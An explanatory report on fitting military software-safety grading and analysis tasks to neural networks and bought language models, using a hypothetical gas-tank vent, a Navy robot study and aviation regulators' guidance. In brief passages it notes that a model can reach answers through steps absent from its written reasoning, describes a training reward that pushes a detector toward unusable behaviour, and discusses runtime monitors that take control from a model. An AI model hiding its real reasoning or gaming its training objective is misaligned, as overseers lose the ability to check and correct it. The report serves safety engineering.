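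The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology. Time pressure matters for category 2, where the person has to act at once. Even if hurry doesn't make people trust the advice more, it leaves them less time to check another source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A test on one control room's staff is therefore weak evidence about another's.

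The most dependable remedy is a safeguard that works without the reader doubting the model's advice, such as a pump that blocks an excessive dose even if the doctor, the nurse and the pharmacist all believe the model. The pump's dose limit must not come from the same model.

### How a function drifts to a higher grade

Suppose the alarm summary starts in category 3 because operators compare it with the separate gauge and alarm before they act. After six months of correct summaries, they stop looking at the gauge. Later, someone switches off the separate alarm because it gives false warnings. The site still has its relief devices, but operators now rely on the summary alone for information. If the relief devices then go out for repair, a missing line in the summary leads directly to a burst, and the function is in category 2.

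If the gauge is still on the wall, a reviewer who works only from the drawings could confirm category 3. The definition does refer to the mechanisms the system includes, but a gauge that nobody reads doesn't detect anything. The chatbot can move further, from category 5 to category 2, when staff who once used it for emails begin to ask it about hazardous work.

Such a change can happen quickly. In July 2024, clinicians at the Kenyan clinics used the tool in 29% to 54% of consultations, depending on the clinic. By September, they used it in more than 60% of consultations at seven of the sixteen clinics, including 81% at one. Greater use means more decisions depend on how well clinicians check the advice, though it doesn't prove that they checked it less.

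The military documents say little about drift beyond the general duty to consider changes in a system's users. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities want analysts to check how people actually operate the system for new hazards and causes, but they don't tell a programme to measure how much people rely on advice. The UK MoD directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) comes closer. It says that where AI advises an operator, the programme should identify the alternative sources of information and where they come from, to understand how much the AI may influence the decision.

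That list of sources is a good starting point for records. For each one, the site can log whether anyone consulted it before acting. Other useful records are:

- the person's own first judgement, the advice and the final decision, stored separately
- the time between the advice appearing and the person acting on it
- what staff did when the model was unavailable, since work that stops during an outage suggests that they no longer use the other sources
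- alarms, gauges and checks that staff have switched off or skipped
- the questions staff ask a general chatbot, checked for hazardous work

The Kenyan review was possible because physicians could compare what clinicians had written before and after the model's advice. With only the final notes, the reviewers could not have told whether a harmful prescription came from the model or from the clinician.

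The overall rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of whether they check it. If a model writes 1,000 alarm summaries and 20 are wrong, an operator who catches every error accepts 980, and one who never checks accepts all 1,000. A rise from 98% to 100% could be mistaken for better advice. The two operators differ only on the 20 wrong summaries, and in normal operation the site may not know which those are.

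Drills with planted errors can measure how often operators miss mistakes. If operators catch all 60 planted errors, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that their miss rate is at most about 5%, provided the drills resemble real work. The site should repeat the drills, because first-month results come from operators who have not yet had a reason to stop checking. If the miss rate rises, the programme can regrade the function, which for a Catastrophic outcome moves it from index 2 to index 1 and adds analysis of the code. It can also restore the protection that justified the original grade, for example by repairing the alarm or adding a pressure switch that works whether or not anyone reads the summary.

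## Can the required analysis be done on a trained model?

Moving the alarm summary from index 2 to index 1 adds a requirement to analyze its code. But a language model writes the summary, and the output depends mostly on the model's weights, not on the short program that runs it. The Department of Defense designed its analysis tasks for software that people write line by line, so engineers have to work out what each task means for a trained model.

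The contractor could build the tank controller by training a small neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, to work the vent from a few sensor readings. Or it could buy a general-purpose language model. The contractor could then send the model text and read its replies, but could not see its weights or training data. Either model could move the vent with no other safeguard, so both have index 1. As with the grades, the interpretations of the standard's tasks below are inferences unless a source is named.

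### Requirements and architecture

Programmers normally work from two layers of requirements. A high-level requirement might be to open the vent within one second of the pressure passing a limit. Low-level requirements break this into parts that a programmer can code directly, and reviewers can then trace every line of code back to a hazard.

A neural network can have the same high-level requirement as ordinary software, but nobody decides what a particular weight should do, so reviewers have no low-level requirements to trace. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) identifies this as the biggest difference between AI and ordinary software. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) says that the specifications of AI systems are often implicit or drawn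 from examples.

The training data therefore serve much of the purpose of a detailed specification. If no example includes a broken pressure sensor, the network has learned nothing about broken sensors, just as a programmer learns nothing about them from a specification that omits them. An analyst can list the hazardous conditions and check that the data include each one with the right answer.

The score that training tries to improve is also a kind of requirement. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a chemical weapons detector whose developers earn rewards for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Similarly, if the tank's developers penalised only bursts, the network might learn to open the vent at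 every small rise in pressure, even when a technician is beside the outlet.

With the bought model, the analyst can write requirements for the whole function but cannot check what the training data cover. Nobody can trace the contractor's instructions to the parts of the model that carry them out, even though those instructions resemble requirements. The department advises its test staff to help negotiate access to training data in the contract, and warns that companies may be reluctant to share synthetic data because they regard it as valuable property. A supplier with millions of other customers has even less reason to grant access.

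Architecture analysis changes least when the software is a trained model. The analyst still diagrams the sensor, the controller and the valve, checks what happens when a message is late or lost, and looks for parts that several safeguards share. The bought model adds a connection to the supplier's servers, which could fail during a surge. The supplier might also replace the model without changing its name, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the version fixed.

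### Design and code

Design analysis of ordinary software includes checking things such as the order in which operations run. For the neural network, analysts can review the choice of inputs, the number of layers and the training method. They may find mistakes, such as a network with far more weights than the data can support, but the review won't show when the network will open the vent.

An analyst might try to prove mathematically that the small network always opens the vent when the pressure reading is above the limit, and such proofs sometimes succeed. According to the Department of Defense, a tool called Neurify has verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical jobs but orders of magnitude smaller than a language model. Most such proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while chips round their results, so a proof may not hold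 exactly for the network as it runs. Without the weights, the buyer of a language model can't attempt a proof.

Code analysis works less well. A typical network performs the same multiplications whatever the input, so one test can run almost every statement, and the few decisions in the code are easy to cover. The contractor could reach full MC/DC, the strictest of the military coverage measures, and learn almost nothing about when the vent opens. The joint services' guide also asks engineers to confirm that every variable has a defined purpose, which they cannot do for individual weights. Reading a language model's written reasoning cannot replace this analysis, because the model can reach an answer through steps it never writes down.

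Much of the system is still ordinary code, including the harness, the tool that moves the valve and the program that prepares the sensor data. Engineers can and should complete every index 1 task on these parts, because a missing bracket in the harness can keep the vent shut however good the model is.

### Safety-specific testing

Engineers can test both controllers, but the results are weaker evidence than they would be for a physical device. If a valve opens correctly at two nearby pressures, an engineer can usually assume that it also works between them. A neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change in the input, so the network may fail on an input that lies between two successful tests. The department warns that standard methods of choosing test points tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

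It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next test. This search needs a simulator the testers have good reason to trust, because a network may respond to details that people and ordinary programs ignore.

Testers also need to know the right answer for each test. When they don't, they can check whether the answer responds correctly to a change in the input, which is called metamorphic testing. If the network opens the vent at one pressure, it should not close it at a higher pressure with everything else the same. Rewording a maintenance record without changing its meaning should not change the language model's decision about the vent.

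Engineers can test a very small network on every possible input. Suppose it has three sensors, each with 4,096 possible readings, and keeps no memory of earlier readings. It can receive about 69 billion different inputs, and a computer that tests a million a second would finish in 19 hours. Two more sensors of the same kind would raise the time to about 36,500 years.

Nagy and Sivapragasam object that if the developers of a learned function as small as this one know every input and its right output, they could write ordinary code. But the contractor may know only what is unsafe, and not the best time to open the vent. A network that saves gas by timing the vent's opening could still pass an exhaustive check that it never holds the vent shut above the limit.

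| Required work | Small network that the contractor trains | Language model that the contractor buys |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Possible for the whole function; data replace the detailed layer | Possible for the whole function only |
| Architecture | Possible | Possible up to the supplier's servers |
| Design | Partly possible, with proofs for small networks | Possible for the harness, not the model |
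| Code | Possible for the surrounding code, uninformative for the weights | Possible for the harness, not the model |
| Safety-specific testing | Possible, and occasionally exhaustive | Possible, but each new version needs its own tests |

### The Navy's delivery robots

In 2021, Nagy, Sivapragasam and their colleague Loren Edwards tried the military method on AI, with funding from the Navy office responsible for weapon safety. They invented a system so that they could follow it from the first drawing to the algorithms. In it, two robots ride partway to their destination on pickup trucks, walk the rest of the way, and each hand a package to the same person. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap.

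A mission planner chooses the robots and their routes. Each robot follows satellite navigation until it gets close, when a neural network takes over and looks for the recipient in camera and infrared images. Another learned function adjusts the robots' speeds so that they arrive together. Arriving together matters for safety because the recipient will not wait for a second package, and a late robot might give its package to whoever is standing there.

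The researchers needed a rule for deciding which functions count as AI. They gave a function one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and one point if they built it from a sample of the cases it would meet. A function with at least one point is an "AI Type". The rule is so broad that an ordinary controller would arguably score a point if an engineer set its pressure limit after bursting ten sample tanks. This is fairly harmless, since the only consequence is a longer list of questions.

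They then made six recommendations:

1. Score each safety-significant function, name its algorithm, and ask whether there is enough data for a deep neural network or whether an older method would do.
2. Ask whether ordinary code could do the job.
3. Justify the function's autonomy, including why a person or conventional technology cannot check it.
4. Record the function's hazards in much the same table as for other software.
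5. Ask how corrupted inputs would affect the function, and whether its training covers them.
6. Ask whether the training data represent the conditions in which the function will work.

The researchers found no gap in how analysts grade functions, since severity, control category and index came out the same whether or not a function used AI. The problem was the tasks required for index 1, which include code-level analysis and MC/DC or an equivalent. The researchers concluded that completing all of these tasks on an AI function would probably be impossible. They advised that, until better analysis methods exist, programmes should reduce either the severity of the harm the software could cause or the software's control over the hazard. For a function with a Catastrophic outcome, they set category 3 as the goal.

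These conclusions rest more on reasoning about designs than on trials. When they reported, the researchers had analysed the designs of all the AI functions, but they were still building the system and had not tested a robot.

Nagy (2022) extended the work in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, which proposed an AI development plan that the government could require in a contract. The plan would include a written justification for using AI and for the function's autonomy. The project also produced fourteen rigor tasks for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on the confidence that a programme needs.

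The tasks are mostly questions, and some of the most important have no agreed standard for an acceptable answer. Nagy called confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" of buying AI, because no official guidance specified how much data was enough or how good it had to be.

### Revision F and other American work

The Air Force had already tried to add AI to the military standard. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a draft of revision F that Air Force Materiel Command wrote in January 2021. Its cover letter noted that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and called revision E "woefully lacking" on AI. The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but left an AI criticality matrix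 and an AI criticality index unfinished.

A separate index for AI would depart from the Navy researchers' conclusion that the existing grades work. It might help if it called for different tasks, such as checks on training data, but would be less useful if it graded the same control and severity again, because analysts would have two numbers for one function and need to decide which to use.

The department did not publish that draft, and in February 2021 it decided to set up the working group that is still reviewing the standard. By August 2023, according to Green, the possible updates included rigor tasks for AI, a plan for managing safety data and a handbook on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega reported 62 gaps in 2024, but the number that concern AI is not public. A technical group had ranked the gaps by priority and proposed broad corrections, and the voting members had six meetings to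 review them between August and October that year.

Mutuel reported in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to update its own software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, for AI. The update would change several steps of the process, which runs from setting severity and control criteria to handling defects. The office expected to review systems whose decisions a person can override, but not yet ones that nobody can override. It also favoured system-theoretic process analysis, Leveson's method of studying unsafe commands, though Mutuel called the method an incomplete solution.

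The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) acknowledges that learned functions typically do not meet all of the service's expectations for verifying software. It tells aircraft programmes to consult airworthiness officials early, since a programme might need a special architecture and its own criteria.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI leaves safety engineering to MIL-STD-882E. The department planned to say more about safety engineering and generative AI, which includes language models, in later editions, and described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

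### Guidance from aviation regulators

In the UK, the Military Aviation Authority first addressed the question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024). The Authority said that no suitable standards existed, promised some, and told developers to follow its existing principles in the meantime. Developers who could not show compliance could support their safety case with rigorous trials and testing.

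In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority recommended that early applications use large, high-quality sets of labelled examples. It also recommended that developers freeze the model before installing it in an aircraft, define the conditions in which it may work, and limit what it can do to the aircraft, for instance by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques. A purchased language model could be frozen if the supplier kept one version available, but the buyer could not show that its training data were of high quality.

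The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), they are meant for AI that assists people and AI that works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper for other regulators, EASA listed the evidence it expects for a declared set of operating conditions, including controls on the choice and labelling of data, robustness tests, and monitoring in service. Much of this evidence could replace the military design and code tasks, though an analyst could not use it to explain why a model behaves as it does.

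The industry standard that could turn such expectations into a routine process is late. SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publishing guidelines on machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the document as under development in June 2026, and its *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

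Some aviation researchers argue that a learned component can already meet DO-178C, the civil standard for aircraft software, at level D. This is the lowest level that requires any work, and it covers software whose failure would cause only minor trouble, such as a little extra work for the crew. Developers must test the software against its high-level requirements, but they don't need to write low-level requirements or measure how much of the code the tests run. Level D therefore omits the parts of the standard that fit a neural network worst.

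The argument is convincing for level D but doesn't help much with the tank. Even with an independent partner at level A, the vent software could go no lower than level C, where low-level requirements and statement coverage are again needed.

### Restricting the model's authority

Engineers who cannot complete the index 1 tasks have four broad choices. The Navy researchers and the Military Aviation Authority both prefer to give the model less control, which is the only one of the four that makes the missing analysis matter less. On the tank, it also changes who can accept the risk if the analysis never happens:

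| Model's role, if a burst is Catastrophic | Index | Analysis hardest to do on the model | Recorded risk if required work is missing | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the vent directly | 1 | Design and code | High | Acquisition executive |
| Moves the vent after approval, with two relief devices | 2 | Design | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Writes a monthly summary, with two relief devices | 3 | Detailed requirements | Medium | Programme manager |

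The most serious objection to the Navy researchers' goal, category 3, is that it does not go far enough. It leads to index 2, which removes the code analysis but still requires a design analysis. The researchers themselves listed as an open question what architecture, design or code analysis could mean when even the developer barely understands the network, and their solution removes only the problem of code analysis.

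Restriction can also remove the reason for using AI. The robots use a neural network because recognising a person in a crowded street is hard with ordinary code. A person could approve each delivery, but they would have to watch the video and may become as inattentive as the coding testers who approved most dangerous commands. Restriction is much less of a drawback on the tank because a mechanical valve can do the essential job.

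### Substituting data and testing

The second choice is to replace the impossible tasks with evidence about the training data and the model's performance. The slides *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) compare an AI system with a person, who needs the right training for a critical task and whom employers expect to succeed most of the time. In its software engineering handbook, NASA similarly calls for acceptance thresholds based on probability before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

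Where AI replaces software or a person, the Military Aviation Authority would consider evidence that the AI performs at least as well overall as what it replaces. The Department of Defense warns that such comparisons are ambiguous. A model could be better than the average operator but worse than the best one, or better on average but more likely to make an extreme mistake. For the tank, the programme would have to specify the measure of comparison, and a lower rate of bursts is the obvious choice.

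The main objection is that testing provides little evidence about rare failures. Under the 3/n rule, the count of successful surges generally restarts with each change to the software. Nobody can reliably predict how much retraining will change a model's performance, so an old result may not hold for the new version.

New versions may come quickly. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, describes a January 2026 order from the US defence secretary that includes an "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to get new models into use within about 30 days of release. A test bench that simulates a twenty-minute surge in real time can run 2,160 surges in 30 days. If none failed, the results would at best support a failure rate of about one in 720 surges, just as the next model arrived. Ten benches would support one in 7,200, provided the simulated surges resembled real ones.

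Examiners know roughly how people fail, so they can assume that a licensed operator who handles ordinary surges will not mistake a slightly noisy reading for an empty tank. They have much less basis for such assumptions about a network, which also weakens the comparison between a person's training and a model's. The Military Aviation Authority accepts testing as evidence but says it is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance."

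### Putting conventional software around the model

The third choice is to let the model operate only while a simpler program can keep it safe. The Department of Defense calls one version of this runtime assurance. A decision module monitors the model and switches control to a less capable but more dependable alternative when there is reason to distrust the output. For example, the input might be unlike anything in the training data, or a tiny change in the input might sharply change the output.

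For the tank, the alternative could be a short program that opens the vent whenever its own sensor reads above the limit, regardless of the model's output. Engineers could perform every index 1 task on that program. The department would also have testers check that the monitor detects trouble in time, that control transfers smoothly in both directions, and that the parts do not interact in unexpected ways.

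But this works only if someone can write the simpler program. A pressure limit is easy to state in code. For the Navy's robots, the monitor would have to determine whether the person ahead was the right recipient, which is the problem the designers used a neural network to solve. For the alarm summary, ordinary code could check that the word "pressure" appears, but it could not reliably detect whether a sentence containing the word was misleading.

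In the military matrix, one independent monitor also leaves the index at 1 if a burst could kill, as the pressure switch does in design B. The programme would still have to do a code analysis of the model.

A change to the hardware could avoid this. If the model controlled only a fill valve, and the gas supply's pressure could never exceed what the steel can hold, none of the model's commands could burst the tank. The model's index would then depend on whatever other harm it could do.

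### Accepting the gap as a risk

Finally, a programme can leave the analysis undone and disclose that. For an index 1 function, this means asking the acquisition executive to accept a High risk. The standard already includes this process, so it needs no new method for AI. It also gives the decision to a senior official, who can ask why the programme needs the model.

The weakness of this rating is that it reflects the missing work and not how well the model performs. A model that failed in one surge out of ten and one that failed in one out of 10,000 would both be rated High if nobody had analysed their weights. If every programme with a powerful model reports a High risk, officials may begin to treat that rating as routine.

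The programme can better inform the decision by attaching the test results, the conditions that the tests left out, and the chance of a burst if the model always fails. For a tank with two relief devices that share a few causes of failure, that chance was about 5 in 100,000 surges. This figure applies to any model that cannot disable the devices. The test results apply only to the version tested, so a programme that changed its model every month would have to ask the official to reassess the risk every month.
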